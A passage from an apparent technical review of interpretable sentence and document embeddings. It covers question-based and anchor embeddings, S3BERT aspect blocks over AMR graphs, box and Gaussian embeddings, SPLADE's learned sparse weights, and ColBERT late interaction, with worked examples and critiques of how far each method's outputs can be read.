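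Performance on all three tasks was highest at a threshold of about 0.3, where a question can count as answered yes even if the model assigns a higher probability to no. Oda and colleagues warn that a person may disagree with many of the answers if the threshold is too low. The threshold that makes the embedding most useful may therefore differ from the one that makes its answers most accurate. A coordinate can help measure similarity by recording that a text is somewhat like the texts for which the answer is yes, but a reader would take it as a statement of fact. The paper includes no broad human evaluation of how often this misleads people.

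Better questions could also come from specialist knowledge. In an earlier system, CHiLL, medical experts wrote yes/no questions about patients' notes, an approach Sun and colleagues consider too expensive to repeat for every new dataset. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QIME*, instead base the questions for a medical embedding on an ontology, a structured catalogue of a field's concepts and the relations between them. They object that earlier methods rely on heuristics or superficial contrasts between texts. For example, notes on type 1 and type 2 diabetes share much of their vocabulary and might end up in one cluster, whereas an ontology would list two diseases. An ontology can improve the choice of questions, but the answers still need checking.

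### Anchor texts instead of questions

The lists are long partly because a yes-or-no answer records so little information. *LDIR* needs only 200 to 500 numbers because each one records how closely a text is related to an anchor text. It chooses the anchors from the same 6.8 million texts by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds a text that is far from all those already chosen, so that the anchors cover as many subjects as possible. It measures relatedness as the cosine between the AnglE embeddings of the text and the anchor, and scores the similarity of two texts as the cosine between their lists of relatedness values.

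With 500 anchors, the scores are 82.8 for similarity, 46.7 for search and 38.7 for clustering. All three are higher than the contrastive questions' scores and much closer to AnglE's own. Some of this closeness is expected, because the coordinates are AnglE scores rather than yes-or-no values.

The greater accuracy makes the score harder to interpret. In an example from *LDIR*, the title of a paper about recognising names in text has a relatedness of 0.76 to an anchor on the same task, but also 0.38 and 0.36 to two anchors about antennas. Almost every anchor contributes something to every score, and a reader can't tell what the 0.38 stands for. *LDIR* rates the method's interpretability as medium, below that of yes/no questions, because overall relatedness is less explicit than a yes or no answer.

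To calculate a cognitive load, *LDIR* sets the 25 highest values of each text to 1 and the rest to 0. The average load is then 14, against 449 for the full set of contrastive questions, but the similarity score drops to 75.9, slightly below the score for the questions. The comparison also favors the anchors, because with only 25 ones per text, the load can't exceed 25 for any pair. The measure also treats an anchor as no harder to understand than a question, although a reader has to work out how a text resembles an anchor such as a title about a "Dual V-Type Linearly Tapered Slot Antenna".

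Making the relatedness more specific can lower accuracy considerably. *LDIR* measured relatedness to 200 anchors with four separate encoders, trained on grammar, meaning, sentiment and inference, so that each number would refer to one kind of resemblance. This version averaged 61.4 over three similarity datasets, compared with about 81 for the ordinary version with 500 anchors.

### Vectors for the senses of a word

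*iBERT* (Anand, Alshomary and McKeown, 2025) builds the readable parts into the encoder. Each token has eight vectors, called senses, that are the same in every sentence. A transformer processes the sentence and assigns a weight to each sense of each token. In the simplest version, the sentence embedding is the average of the resulting weighted sums of senses. The senses emerge in training and are not dictionary meanings. The researchers named them afterwards by checking which properties of a text each one responded to.

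Unlike subspaces reserved for single aspects of meaning, the eight senses also share the same coordinates, and the embedding is the sum of the senses. The dot product of two texts' embeddings therefore splits into 64 terms, one for each pairing of a sense from the first text with a sense from the second. Eight of these terms compare a sense with itself, but the other 56 compare different senses, such as one associated with sarcasm and one with capital letters, and have no obvious interpretation.

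The *iBERT* experiments test writing style, so their scores can't be compared with those for questions and anchors. After training on texts with the same content in different styles, *iBERT* reached 38.3 percent on a test of recognising styles, and a BERT model trained the same way reached 31.6 percent. On longer texts, *iBERT* was worse than BERT at telling whether two texts had the same author, scoring about 59 against BERT's 63.5, where guessing gives 50. When the training data was labelled only by author, not by style, *iBERT*'s accuracy at separating opposite styles, such as formal and informal, fell to 8 percent or less, while BERT's was 27.5 percent.

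Anand and colleagues tested the names by deleting one sense at a time and measuring the remaining distance between texts in opposite styles. Deleting the sense associated with lower-case writing and misspellings cut the distance for those styles by 66 percent. For all other styles, they report an average increase of about 4 percent and conclude that the effect is local. But the average distance for those other styles, given in the same table, fell from 0.414 to 0.324, or 22 percent. Both figures can be correct, because an average of percentages gives extra weight to styles that started close together. Deleting the sense named "grammatical commitment" cut the distance between its own styles by only 7 percent, but cut the average for the others from 0.488 to 0.347, or 29 percent, so the name describes only a small part of what the vector contributes.

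## Can similarity be divided into aspects of meaning?

"Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" differ only in the number of singers, but a single similarity score can't show that. An embedding divided by aspect would give the pair separate scores for aspects such as quantity, negation, and who does what, and only the quantity score should be low.

In such an embedding, each name refers to a block of coordinates, and researchers choose the names before training. In *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, Opitz and Frank (2022) built one called S3BERT by retraining a Sentence-BERT encoder. This required many sentence pairs with a separate similarity value for each aspect, which they calculated from graphs.

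### Scoring aspects on meaning graphs

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a notation that represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. Nodes stand for events, people and things, and labelled edges for the relations between them. In the graph for "Two men are singing", the top node (the root) stands for the singing event. An edge labelled ARG0, which marks the doer, leads from the root to a node for the men, and an edge labelled "quant" leads from that node to the number 2. The graph for "Three men are singing" has a 3 in place of the 2.

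SMATCH, a standard metric, pairs up the nodes of two graphs so that as many facts as possible agree. Each singing graph contains five facts: there is a singing event, there are men, the men do the singing, their number is 2 (or 3), and the singing is the root. All but the number agree, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. If the graphs differ in size, the score is the harmonic mean of the proportions of facts that match in each graph.

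A metric can also compare just one part of the graphs. A metric for quantity compares only the numbers and scores the singing pair 0, while a metric for semantic roles (who does what to whom) scores it 1. Opitz and Frank used 15 metrics. Three compare whole graphs, and the others cover aspects such as negation, named entities, coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) and the sentence's focus, which they approximate by comparing the graphs' roots. If neither graph contains the structure a metric compares, the metric is set to 1, so two sentences without negation score 1 on negation.

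This metric detects only explicit negation. "The court dismissed the appeal" and "The court allowed the appeal" would score 1, because neither graph contains a negation. The opposite outcomes would appear in the comparison of event types instead.

### Training one block for each metric

The encoder's embeddings have 384 coordinates. S3BERT gives each of the 15 metrics a block of 16 and leaves the other 144 as a residual, for whatever the metrics don't cover. Training changes only the encoder's last two layers and reduces the sum of two losses. The first compares the cosine of each pair of blocks with the corresponding metric:

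aspect loss = average over k of [Mₖ − βₖ cos(Fₖ, F′ₖ)]²,

where Mₖ is the value of metric k for the two sentences, Fₖ and F′ₖ are their blocks for that metric, and βₖ is a learned number that adjusts the scale. Suppose the quantity blocks of the singing pair start with a cosine of 0.6 and β is 1. The metric is 0, so the squared error is 0.36, and training turns the two blocks away from each other.

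With this loss alone the encoder would forget much of what it knew, because the graph metrics agree with human similarity ratings less well than the encoder does. The second loss, the consistency loss, keeps the overall score close to that of a frozen copy of the original encoder:

consistency loss = [cos(e₀, e′₀) − cos(e, e′)]²,

where e₀ and e′₀ are the frozen copy's embeddings and e and e′ are the new ones. If the quantity blocks move apart, the rest of the embedding has to compensate.

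The training data came from 1.5 million sentence pairs, each matched with an unrelated pair for contrast. Parsing the sentences into graphs took about three weeks, and computing the metrics took another three days. The trained encoder requires neither step and compares 1,000 pairs in about a second, while parsing the same pairs took 31 minutes.

### How well the blocks and the overall score hold up

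The table shows rank correlations (times 100) with seven of the metrics on 2,500 pairs of similar sentences held out from training. The first column of figures uses the original encoder's whole embedding. For the second, an optimisation program searched for the best way to divide the original coordinates among the aspects.

| Aspect | Whole original embedding | Best original coordinates | S3BERT block |
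|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 11.5 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Shared concepts | 76.7 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| Types of event | 46.0 | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| Semantic roles | 48.3 | 44.9 | 60.8 |
| Named entities | −14.4 | −0.3 | 51.1 |
| Coreference | 23.2 | 13.6 | 43.3 |
| Negation | −2.0 | 3.4 | 33.0 |

The original score barely reflects quantity, named entities or negation, but training makes all three measurable. The original encoder may still have held information that the middle column doesn't show, because the program could only choose among existing coordinates, and an aspect may lie along a direction that runs across many of them. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* reports that some aspects of meaning occupy separate linear subspaces of sentence embeddings.

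Even S3BERT captures negation poorly. Dropping the consistency loss raises the correlation for negation only to 34.5, so the compromise between the two losses doesn't explain the weak result. One possible reason is that few captions and questions contain a negation, which would leave most pairs tied at a value of 1.

After the reorganisation, the overall score matched human ratings about as well as the original encoder's score did, with correlations of 83.7 against 83.1 on a similarity dataset and 79.1 against 78.9 on a relatedness dataset. Without the consistency loss, the correlations fell to 51.7 and 58.1, about the level of SMATCH. On pairs of arguments about controversial topics, S3BERT did slightly better than the original encoder, with a correlation of 56.4 against 54.2.

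Scores for individual pairs are less consistent. For "The man likes cheese" and "The man doesn't like cheese", the concept blocks have a cosine of 0.90 and the negation blocks −0.30, as expected. But "A dog is teasing a monkey at the zoo" and "A monkey is teasing a dog at the zoo" get 0.96 for semantic roles, although the roles are reversed. "The cat scratches itself" and "The cat scratches another cat" get only 0.56 for negation, even though neither sentence contains a negation.

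### Do the aspects explain the score?

A block can measure its aspect well and still have little influence on the overall score. The overall cosine is a weighted sum of the block cosines:

cos(e, e′) = Σ wₖ cos(Fₖ, F′ₖ), with wₖ = ‖Fₖ‖ ‖F′ₖ‖ / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖),

where the sum includes the residual. The weights depend on the lengths of the blocks. If the quantity block has a fifth of the length of the whole embedding in both texts, its weight is 0.04, and even a fall in its cosine from 1 to 0 lowers the score by only 0.04. The examples that Opitz and Frank give list the block cosines without these weights.

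The weights seem to matter in their examples. In the cheese example, S3BERT's overall score is 0.77, barely below the original encoder's 0.80, despite the strongly negative value for negation. For "two cats are looking at a window" and "a white cat looking out of a window", the quantity blocks have a cosine of −0.15, but the overall score is 0.72, slightly higher than the original encoder's. Human raters gave the pair 0.52. Opitz and Frank present the low quantity value as a possible reason for the raters' lower score, and it may well be one, but it can't explain why the model's own score is high.

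The unnamed residual nearly reproduces the model's scores by itself. On the similarity dataset, the cosines of the residual blocks have a rank correlation of 99.3 with the overall scores, against 88.3 for the concept blocks and 61.9 for negation. The two losses allow this because the aspect loss depends only on the angles between blocks, so training could make the named blocks very short and let the residual determine most of the overall score. Correlations don't show how much each block contributes, since the blocks also correlate with one another. The weight of each block in the overall score would show this and is easy to compute. Anyone who presents aspect scores to users as reasons for a ranking should also show these weights.

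The rotation problem also applies within each block, because rotating all the quantity blocks together within their 16 coordinates would leave both losses unchanged. The similarity between two quantity blocks is therefore meaningful, even though their individual coordinates are not. A reader also cannot find the number 2 in the embedding of "Two men are singing". S3BERT's blocks can be interpreted only by comparing two texts, whereas an embedding made of yes/no answers describes each text on its own.

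### Aspects chosen by the user

AMR supplies a fixed list of aspects, and few lawyers would need some of them, such as coreference. XPLAINSIM, a toolkit that Opitz and colleagues released in 2026, extends the method to any aspect the user can write a metric for. The user supplies pairs of texts and functions that score them, for example by counting shared words or comparing the names that a tagging program finds. The toolkit then trains a block for each function while keeping the overall score close to a reference model's. To distinguish dismissed appeals from allowed ones, a law firm could define a metric that is 1 if two decisions have the same outcome and 0 otherwise.

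The metrics can be imprecise, but the block also learns their errors. When S3BERT was trained with an older parser whose graphs scored more than 20 points lower on AMR benchmarks, the correlations fell by only 1 to 3 points. Random errors tend to average out over a million examples, but the block would still learn systematic ones, such as those of a name tagger that overlooks company names.

Separate embeddings for each aspect avoid the dominant residual problem, because each score comes from one aspect only. *SemCSE-Multi* (2025) does this for scientific texts and adds a decoder that turns an aspect's embedding back into a summarising sentence. It tested the decoder by measuring perplexity on the true summaries, which is lower when the decoder gives their words higher probability. Perplexity was much lower with the matching embedding than with another text's embedding or with none, so the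 decoder was using information specific to the text. Readers can therefore see roughly what an embedding records about an aspect such as a paper's methods. However, the decoded sentences don't show how much each point contributed to a similarity score.

A system can also apply the aspect before encoding the text. *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (2026) tests systems in which a language model first selects or summarises the parts of a document that concern the aspect, and an ordinary encoder then embeds only the result. In the version that selects a single sentence, the choice of language model mattered far more than the choice of encoder. Average performance was 0.107 with a LLaMA model of 1 billion parameters and 0.587 with one of 70 billion. With the larger model, scores ranged only from 0.575 to 0.596 across nine encoders. Users can check which sentence was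 selected from each document, but the comparison of the two sentences remains opaque.

### Comparing the graphs themselves

A user who wants to trace every step can skip the encoder and compare the graphs directly. XPLAINSIM includes a parser and a matching program for this. It also has a module that attributes an encoder's scores to pairs of words. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, "Barack Obama holds a talk" and "Hillary Clinton holds a talk" score 80 out of 100 overall, 71 for the agent, 60 for named entities and 100 for negation.

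Readers can check these numbers by hand. Each graph contains ten facts, and eight of them match; the first name and the surname differ. The named-entity part has five facts (a person, a name, the link between them and the two words of the name), and three of them match. The 100 for negation only means that neither sentence is negated.

Graphs also show the reversal that S3BERT's role blocks missed. The graphs of the two sentences about the dog and the monkey agree on the animals, the teasing and the zoo, but the edges marking who teases and who is teased are swapped between the animals. Counted the same way, six of the eight facts match.

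This approach depends on the parser building the right graphs. The toolkit's best parser scores 83.7 out of 100 against graphs made by people, so if errors were evenly spread, a graph with ten facts would contain one or two wrong ones. The parser is likely to do worse on a legal judgment, which has long sentences and specialised vocabulary. The notation also doesn't represent the scope of quantifiers, so it can't distinguish one brief that every judge read from a different brief for each judge. Finally, graph scores follow human ratings much less closely than encoder scores do. In Opitz and Frank's tests on the similarity dataset, the graph metrics reached correlations of 57 to 64, while the encoder reached 83.

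Graphs may therefore be more useful for studying what people mean by "similar" than for ranking search results. In the pilot study that found that negation and names matter more for similarity than for relatedness, Opitz and colleagues used graphs of 1,371 sentence pairs rated for similarity and 9,927 rated for relatedness. For each aspect, they kept only the pairs whose graphs differed in it, because otherwise the many pairs without negation, for instance, would have distorted the result for negation. They also found that similarity ratings depended more on who or what undergoes an action, while relatedness ratings depended more on who performs it.

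The two sets of ratings are for different sentences, so some of the contrast may come from the texts rather than the question raters answered. The choice of texts can make a large difference. For example, the cosine similarity between S3BERT's quantity blocks had a correlation of 51.6 with human ratings of ordinary sentence pairs, but −4.2 with ratings of arguments. Opitz and Frank suggest that people comparing arguments focus on the general claim rather than exact numbers.

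### Texts as regions instead of points

If "Two men are singing" is true, so is "Men are singing", but the reverse doesn't hold. Cosines can't represent this one-way relation because they are symmetric, but regions of space can, since one region may lie inside another.

The simplest region to compute with is a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. For example, two boxes with one corner at the origin and sides (2, 3) and (3, 2) each have an area of 6. Their overlap is a square with sides of 2 and an area of 4, so their union has an area of 6 + 6 − 4 = 8. Dividing the overlap by the union gives 0.5, a symmetric measure of similarity. Dividing the overlap by the area of one box gives 4/6, or about 0.67, which measures how much of that box lies inside the other.

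Here containment happens to be equal in both directions. If the second box is replaced with one of sides (2, 1), the overlap is 2. The small box then lies entirely inside the large one (2/2 = 1), but only a third of the large box lies inside the small one (2/6). If the large box stands for "Men are singing" and the small one for "Two men are singing", the ratios show which statement is more general. *Box Embeddings* (Chheda, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) describes a software library for such models and interprets these ratios as conditional probabilities. The first ratio is the probability that men are singing, given that two men are.

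Boxes also avoid part of the rotation problem. Rotating them all by 45 degrees would leave their sides no longer parallel to the axes, so unlike with cosines, the axes are not arbitrary. But the axes still have no names, so a reader can see that one text's box contains another's without learning which property of the texts each axis represents.

The volume of a box can become extremely small or large as the number of dimensions grows. A box with sides of 0.5 has an area of 0.25 in two dimensions and a volume of about 10⁻³⁰ in a hundred. The proportion of one box that another covers also shrinks. If one box covers 90 percent of another's side in each of a hundred dimensions, it covers only about 0.003 percent of the volume (0.9¹⁰⁰). Chheda and colleagues warn that beyond about five dimensions, multiplying the sides directly often produces numbers too large or too small for a computer to represent,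 so their library adds the logarithms of the sides instead.

Logarithms don't help when two boxes don't overlap, and a gap in a single dimension is enough to prevent overlap. If each of a hundred dimensions had an independent 1 percent chance of a gap, 63 percent of pairs would have zero overlap. Moving such boxes slightly closer leaves the overlap at zero, so the overlap doesn't indicate which way to move them during training. Soft boxes replace each side length x with T log(1 + exp(x/T)), which is always positive, where T is a temperature. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 3 (x = −3) counts as a side of 0.05 and a gap of 1 as 0.31, so narrowing the gap raises the overlap and training can proceed.

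Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings*, point out that nested boxes have a similar problem, because a small box can move around inside a large one without changing the overlap. They treat the corners of every box as random variables and use the expected volume of the overlap, which depends on all the corners of both boxes. This improves training but makes the geometry harder to interpret. Boxes that don't touch now have a positive overlap, and the approximation used for containment is consistently lower than the true expected value.

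Much of the evidence for boxes concerns words, which have a ready-made hierarchy that sentences lack. Chheda and colleagues trained boxes on such a hierarchy of 82,114 noun entries, in which "basil" belongs under "herb". Given the direct links and half of the indirect ones, the boxes predicted the remaining links with an F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) of 94.2 out of 100.

Gaussian embeddings replace the box with a bell-shaped cloud that has a centre and a variance, or spread, in each dimension. Vilnis and McCallum (2014) introduced them for words in *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding* and learned the centres and variances from data. The variance is meant to express generality, so "herb" should have a wider cloud than "basil". Vilnis and McCallum compare two clouds with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small when the first cloud lies within the second.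 For two one-dimensional clouds with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the divergence is 0.32 from the narrow cloud to the wide one and 0.81 in the other direction.

*Sentence Representations via Gaussian Embedding* (Yoda, Tsukagoshi and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to sentences, representing each one as a Gaussian distribution instead of a single point. The model recognised whether one sentence follows from another about as well as earlier models did. It could also estimate which sentence follows from the other, which is difficult with single points. Readers can interpret a sentence's variance as well as its position, but a large variance doesn't show in what respect the sentence is general.

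## What do sparse vectors over a vocabulary show?

The axes of a box embedding are fixed, but they have no names. If an embedding has one coordinate for every word in a vocabulary, each axis has a name, and a similarity score becomes a list of words with a number beside each. The simplest case is the list of word counts, also called a bag of words because it ignores word order. Mackenzie, Trotman and Lin (2021), in *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations*, give a general formula for scoring a document d against a query q:

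score(q, d) = Σ w_q(t) × w_d(t),

where the sum runs over the words t that occur in both. Search methods differ in how they set the weights.

BM25 usually gives each query word a weight of 1 and each document word the weight

w_d(t) = idf(t) × f(k + 1) / [f + k(1 − b + bL/A)],

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, A is the average length in the collection, and idf(t) is larger for rarer words. For MS MARCO, Mackenzie and colleagues set the constants k and b to 0.82 and 0.68. In a document of average length, the fraction is then 1 for a word that occurs once, 1.29 for one that occurs twice and 1.68 for one that occurs ten times, so repeating a word soon stops helping.

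Anyone with the word counts can recompute a BM25 score, so the list of shared words and their weights fully explains it. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, note that researchers generally regard BM25 as inherently explainable and also use it to imitate opaque ranking models.

But BM25 gives the query "car repair" and the document "How to fix an automobile" a score of zero because they share no words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "car" and "automobile" to illustrate this vocabulary mismatch. Opitz and colleagues link the poor benchmark results of bags of words partly to their inability to match paraphrases.

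### How SPLADE adds words to a text

Learned sparse retrieval keeps the sum over vocabulary entries but uses a neural network to set the weights. Some early models only reweighted the words already in a text. SPLADE (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2021) can also give weight to words that the text doesn't contain, which is called expansion.

It does this with a part of BERT that most encoders discard. BERT learned language by predicting hidden words from their context. For this task it has a language-model head, which gives each of the 30,522 words and word pieces in its vocabulary a score at every position in the text. At the position of "automobile", for example, "car" is likely to score highly because it would fit there too. SPLADE treats these scores as measures of importance and combines them into one weight for each vocabulary entry j:

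w_j = max over positions i of log(1 + ReLU(s_ij)),

where s_ij is the head's score for entry j at position i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The logarithm prevents a few entries from dominating. If the head gives "car" a score of 3 at "automobile" and 1 at "fix", the two values are log 4 = 1.39 and log 2 = 0.69, and the document's weight for "car" is 1.39.

The original model added the values from all positions. Two months later, *SPLADE v2* (Formal, Piwowarski and colleagues, 2021) took the maximum instead, to improve search results. Taking the maximum also makes a weight easier to trace, because the weight comes from a single position.

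Training combines a contrastive loss with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. The penalty averages each vocabulary entry's weight over a batch of texts, squares each average and adds up the squares. In a batch of two texts, a word with weight 1 in both adds 1² = 1 to the penalty. Two different words, each with weight 1 in only one of the texts, together add 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The penalty therefore favours words that few texts share. It is meant to speed up search, and any gain in readability is a side effect. A search engine stores a list of matching texts for every word, and long lists take longer to process.

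The table shows how the car example might work, with invented weights.

| Entry | Where the word occurs | Query weight | Document weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | Query only | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.80 |
| repair | Query only | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.80 |
| automobile | Document only | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.52 |
| fix | Document only | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| vehicle | Neither | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Total | | | | 7.20 |

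Every contribution depends on at least one added word, and "vehicle" contributes even though neither text contains it.

The list is also short enough to read. In Mackenzie and colleagues' replication of SPLADE v2, queries had 25 active entries on average and passages had 229. Explaining why an average query matches a passage therefore takes at most about 25 lines, far fewer than the 449 shared answers of the contrastive questions. Two passages could share many more than 25 entries, so explaining their similarity could take a longer list.

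### Search quality in 2021 and since

Unlike the contrastive questions, SPLADE clearly beats BM25 at search, at least on MS MARCO, the collection it was trained on. The last two rows of the table come from SBERT's *Pretrained Models*, a list of models for a widely used software library, and the other rows come from *SPLADE v2*. The MS MARCO column gives the mean reciprocal rank, counting only the first ten results. The last column uses the same search measure as the tables for yes/no questions, averaged over 13 collections the models were not trained on. All figures are multiplied by 100.

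| Model | Type | MS MARCO | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word counts | 18.4 | 45.6 |
| TAS-B | Dense | 34.7 | 43.7 |
| SPLADE, original | Learned sparse | 32.2 | 45.1 |
| SPLADE v2, maximum only | Learned sparse | 34.0 | 46.4 |
| SPLADE v2, with distillation | Learned sparse | 36.8 | 50.6 |
| SPLADE-v3-DistilBERT | Learned sparse | 38.7 | 50.0 |
| SPLADE-v3-Lexical | Learned sparse | 40.0 | 49.1 |

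Distillation here means training the model to imitate the scores of a slower network that processes both texts together. With distillation, SPLADE v2 came close to the MS MARCO score of 37.0 achieved by RocketQA, the best dense model in the 2021 comparison.

Learned sparse models' scores on that collection have continued to improve. Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026), in *Understanding Wacky Weights*, measured 40.3 for SPLADE-v3, against 27.5 for the best of three systems that add words separately and then apply BM25. These comparisons don't include the much larger dense models of 2026, so they don't show how far learned sparse models now trail them.

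The advantage over BM25 is much smaller on other collections, and it depends heavily on the training data. When Polyakov and colleagues trained SPLADE v2 on questions from another dataset, Natural Questions, its score on MS MARCO fell from 34.2 to 18.7, about the same as BM25's. The added words therefore reflect the kinds of queries and passages in the training set as well as general knowledge of synonyms.

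### Commas, stop words and Edmund

Some of the words SPLADE adds make sense. In an example from Formal and colleagues, it adds "leg", "bones", "exercise" and "treatment" to a passage about correcting bow legs. It also adds "arrow", apparently from another sense of "bow", and gives it a higher weight than "exercise". A reader can see this mistake immediately.

Other additions are harder to understand. For the query "androgen receptor define", Mackenzie and colleagues found that SPLADE v2 added reasonable terms such as "hormone" (weight 179), "definition" (162) and "meaning" (99), but also "is" (70), a comma (68) and "the" (56). The comma had a higher weight than "define" (59), which was in the query. Mackenzie and colleagues call such values "wacky weights".

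Even a sensible weight can have a misleading label. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "androgen", so it splits the word into "and" and "rogen". The "and" in this query had a weight of 225, but it shares a vocabulary entry with the conjunction, so a reader who saw a match on "and" could not tell whether the document contained "androgen" or the conjunction.

Porco, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *An Alternative to FLOPS Regularization to Effectively Productionize SPLADE-Doc*, found a more extreme case in SPLADE-doc. This variant expands only the documents and gives every word in the query a weight of 1. For a passage about measuring the burden of disease, the highest weights went to "what" (6.18), "is" (5.5), "of" (5.1) and "the" (4.87). "Disease" came fourteenth with 3.89, just ahead of "burden" with 3.72. For the query "what is the burden of disease", the passage would score 29.26, with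 74 percent coming from "what", "is", "the" and "of".

That percentage describes the score and may not explain the ranking. The most common entry was active in 95.8 percent of the documents, and adding the same amount to every document's score doesn't change their ranking. Explaining why one passage ranks above another requires comparing their contributions word by word. A difference in the weight of "what" could still matter. "Definition" and "mean" are also among the passage's top 20 entries, so the high weights for "what" and "is" may indicate that the passage answers a question of the form "What is …?" That would be a good reason for a match, but the list of words doesn't show this directly.

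### Do the odd words carry information?

SPLADE can use almost any words to store information about relevance. In *Exploring the Representation Power of SPLADE Models*, Mackenzie, Zhuang and Zuccon (2023) restricted the model's vocabulary to words that are of little use for search, such as stop words or random words. According to Polyakov and colleagues, the restricted models performed worse than the full model but better than BM25 on MS MARCO.

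The training objective helps explain why this is possible. If the weights for "hormone" and the comma were swapped in every text, all the scores would stay the same, because each sum would contain the same products. The sparsity penalty would not change either, because it is the same for all entries. The objective therefore doesn't depend on whether a weight is on the right word. The entries start out with their ordinary meanings only because SPLADE begins with BERT's language-model head, and further training can change them. SPLADE's axes are more stable than those of a dense embedding, since most rotations would produce negative weights and fill in the zeros, but an axis may not keep the meaning of the word it is labeled with.

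*Multimodal Learned Sparse Retrieval with Probabilistic Expansion Control* (2024) converts dense vectors for images and their captions into weights over a vocabulary, and shows how far the words' meanings can shift. At most one of the 20 highest-weighted words came from the caption when expansion was not controlled, compared with three to five when it was.

Polyakov and colleagues looked for such words systematically. They count an added word as wacky if it is unimportant in the documents the model retrieves. A word is more important the more often it occurs in those documents and the rarer it is in the whole collection. This definition requires no human judgment, but it can count a good synonym as wacky if the retrieved documents don't use it. In SPLADE v2, the highest wackiness scores went mostly to punctuation and to names such as "Edmund", "Janet" and "Mira".

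The researchers then removed the wackiest words from the expanded queries and compared the effect with removing the same number of random added words. Removing up to 1,000 wacky words did no more harm than removing random ones. When they removed many more, SPLADE-v3 lost significantly more accuracy on MS MARCO than with random removals, but SPLADE v2 did not. The loss was largest when measured over the first ten results and almost disappeared over the first thousand, which suggests that SPLADE-v3 uses wacky words to adjust the order of the top documents. On nine of ten other collections, removing wacky words did no more harm than removing random ones. Polyakov and colleagues suspect that the model uses them to overfit to its training collection.

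People may be able to learn what a few of the odd words mean. In an informal check, the researchers found that "Pedro" could stand for ideas related to Latin America. A user who knew this could interpret a match on "Pedro" correctly, but one who didn't might think both texts mention a man named Pedro.

### Making the added words easier to read

Designers can reduce the number of odd words, sometimes with little loss in retrieval quality. Replacing the squared penalty with one on the total weight of each text gave the lowest wackiness of the SPLADE models that Polyakov and colleagues tested. That model scored 33.8 on MS MARCO, against 34.2 with the squared penalty, and the difference was not statistically significant.

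Porco and colleagues instead increased the penalty on entries that are active in more than about a tenth of the documents. The most common entry was then active in 8 percent of documents instead of 95.8 percent, and the list for the disease passage began with "burden", "disease" and "estimates". The list still included "who", which in this passage means the World Health Organization. The more readable model's score on MS MARCO fell from 32.2 to 30.0, but it generalised better, with improved results on 12 of 13 other collections. It still did worse than BM25 on nine of those 13.

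A larger vocabulary makes the vectors harder to read. *Understanding Wacky Weights* reports the highest wackiness for two models with vocabularies of about 50,000 entries instead of 30,000. *The Role of Vocabularies in Learning Sparse Representations for Ranking* (2025) finds that a larger vocabulary helps a model distinguish between texts even when the texts' weights are heavily pruned. It concludes that the vocabulary determines how much a representation can express, which differs from its usual role of listing a language's words. A designer who wants accuracy therefore has a reason to add entries, even if people can't interpret all of them. Other methods, such as the one in *Latent Terms* (2026), replace the fixed vocabulary with entries learned from an already trained dense model.

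### An exact sum of unexplained weights

Deleting an entry from SPLADE's list of contributions lowers the score by exactly that entry's contribution. Without the entry for "car", the example scores 4.40 instead of 7.20. The contributions add up to the full score, and no separate explanation method is needed.

Deleting a word from the text is different, because the encoder then recomputes all the weights. Without "automobile", the document would probably lose most of its weight for "car" and "vehicle", and perhaps some for "repair", since people repair many things besides cars. A reader can't predict these changes from the table of contributions. With max pooling, a reader can find the position that gave "car" its weight, but the vector at that position also depends on the surrounding text, so other words may have contributed.

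SPLADE-doc avoids part of this problem by taking its query weights directly from the words the user typed, which leaves only the document weights to explain. In the *SPLADE v2* experiments, this change reduced the MS MARCO score from 34.0 to 32.2. BM25 has no unexplained weights, but it scored 18.4.

Matches that look sensible need the same caution as odd ones. *Efficient and Interpretable Information Retrieval for Product Question Answering with Heterogeneous Data* (2024) presents four examples in which added words such as "time", "light" and "power" connect a customer's question with the text that answers it. It interprets these words as the implicit idea the two texts share. The words are plausible reasons for the matches and did contribute to the scores, but the examples don't show why the encoder added them.

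The chosen words could even misdescribe the text. BERT's head gives high scores to words that fit the context, and both "dismissed" and "allowed" fit in "The court … the appeal". If training did not correct this, a decision that allowed an appeal could receive some weight for "dismissed". A lawyer searching for dismissed appeals would then see "dismissed" in the list of matching words, and the word would have contributed to the score as shown, even though the appeal had succeeded.

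## What does matching two sets of vectors show?

SPLADE can match "car" with "automobile" only if both texts have weight on the same vocabulary entry. Late interaction keeps a vector for every token, so it can compare the vectors for the two words directly. *ColBERT* (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020) introduced this approach for search.

### How ColBERT adds up matches

ColBERT runs the query and the document through BERT separately, reduces each token's vector to 128 numbers and scales it to length 1. For every query vector qᵢ, it finds the document vector dⱼ with the highest dot product, then adds up these maxima:

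score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ).

This rule is known as MaxSim. Suppose the query is "kitten drinks", the document is "cat quietly slurps", and the dot products are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | cat | quietly | slurps |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitten | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| drinks | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The highest values in the two rows are 0.9 and 0.7, so the score is 1.6. The table also gives an alignment: "kitten" matches "cat", "drinks" matches "slurps", and "quietly" contributes nothing to the score. Average pooling would use all six numbers, but with MaxSim a reader needs only one match per query vector, however long the document is.

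*A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) points out that if identical tokens had a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the score would count the query tokens that occur in the document. ColBERT extends this kind of keyword search by giving partial credit for related words.

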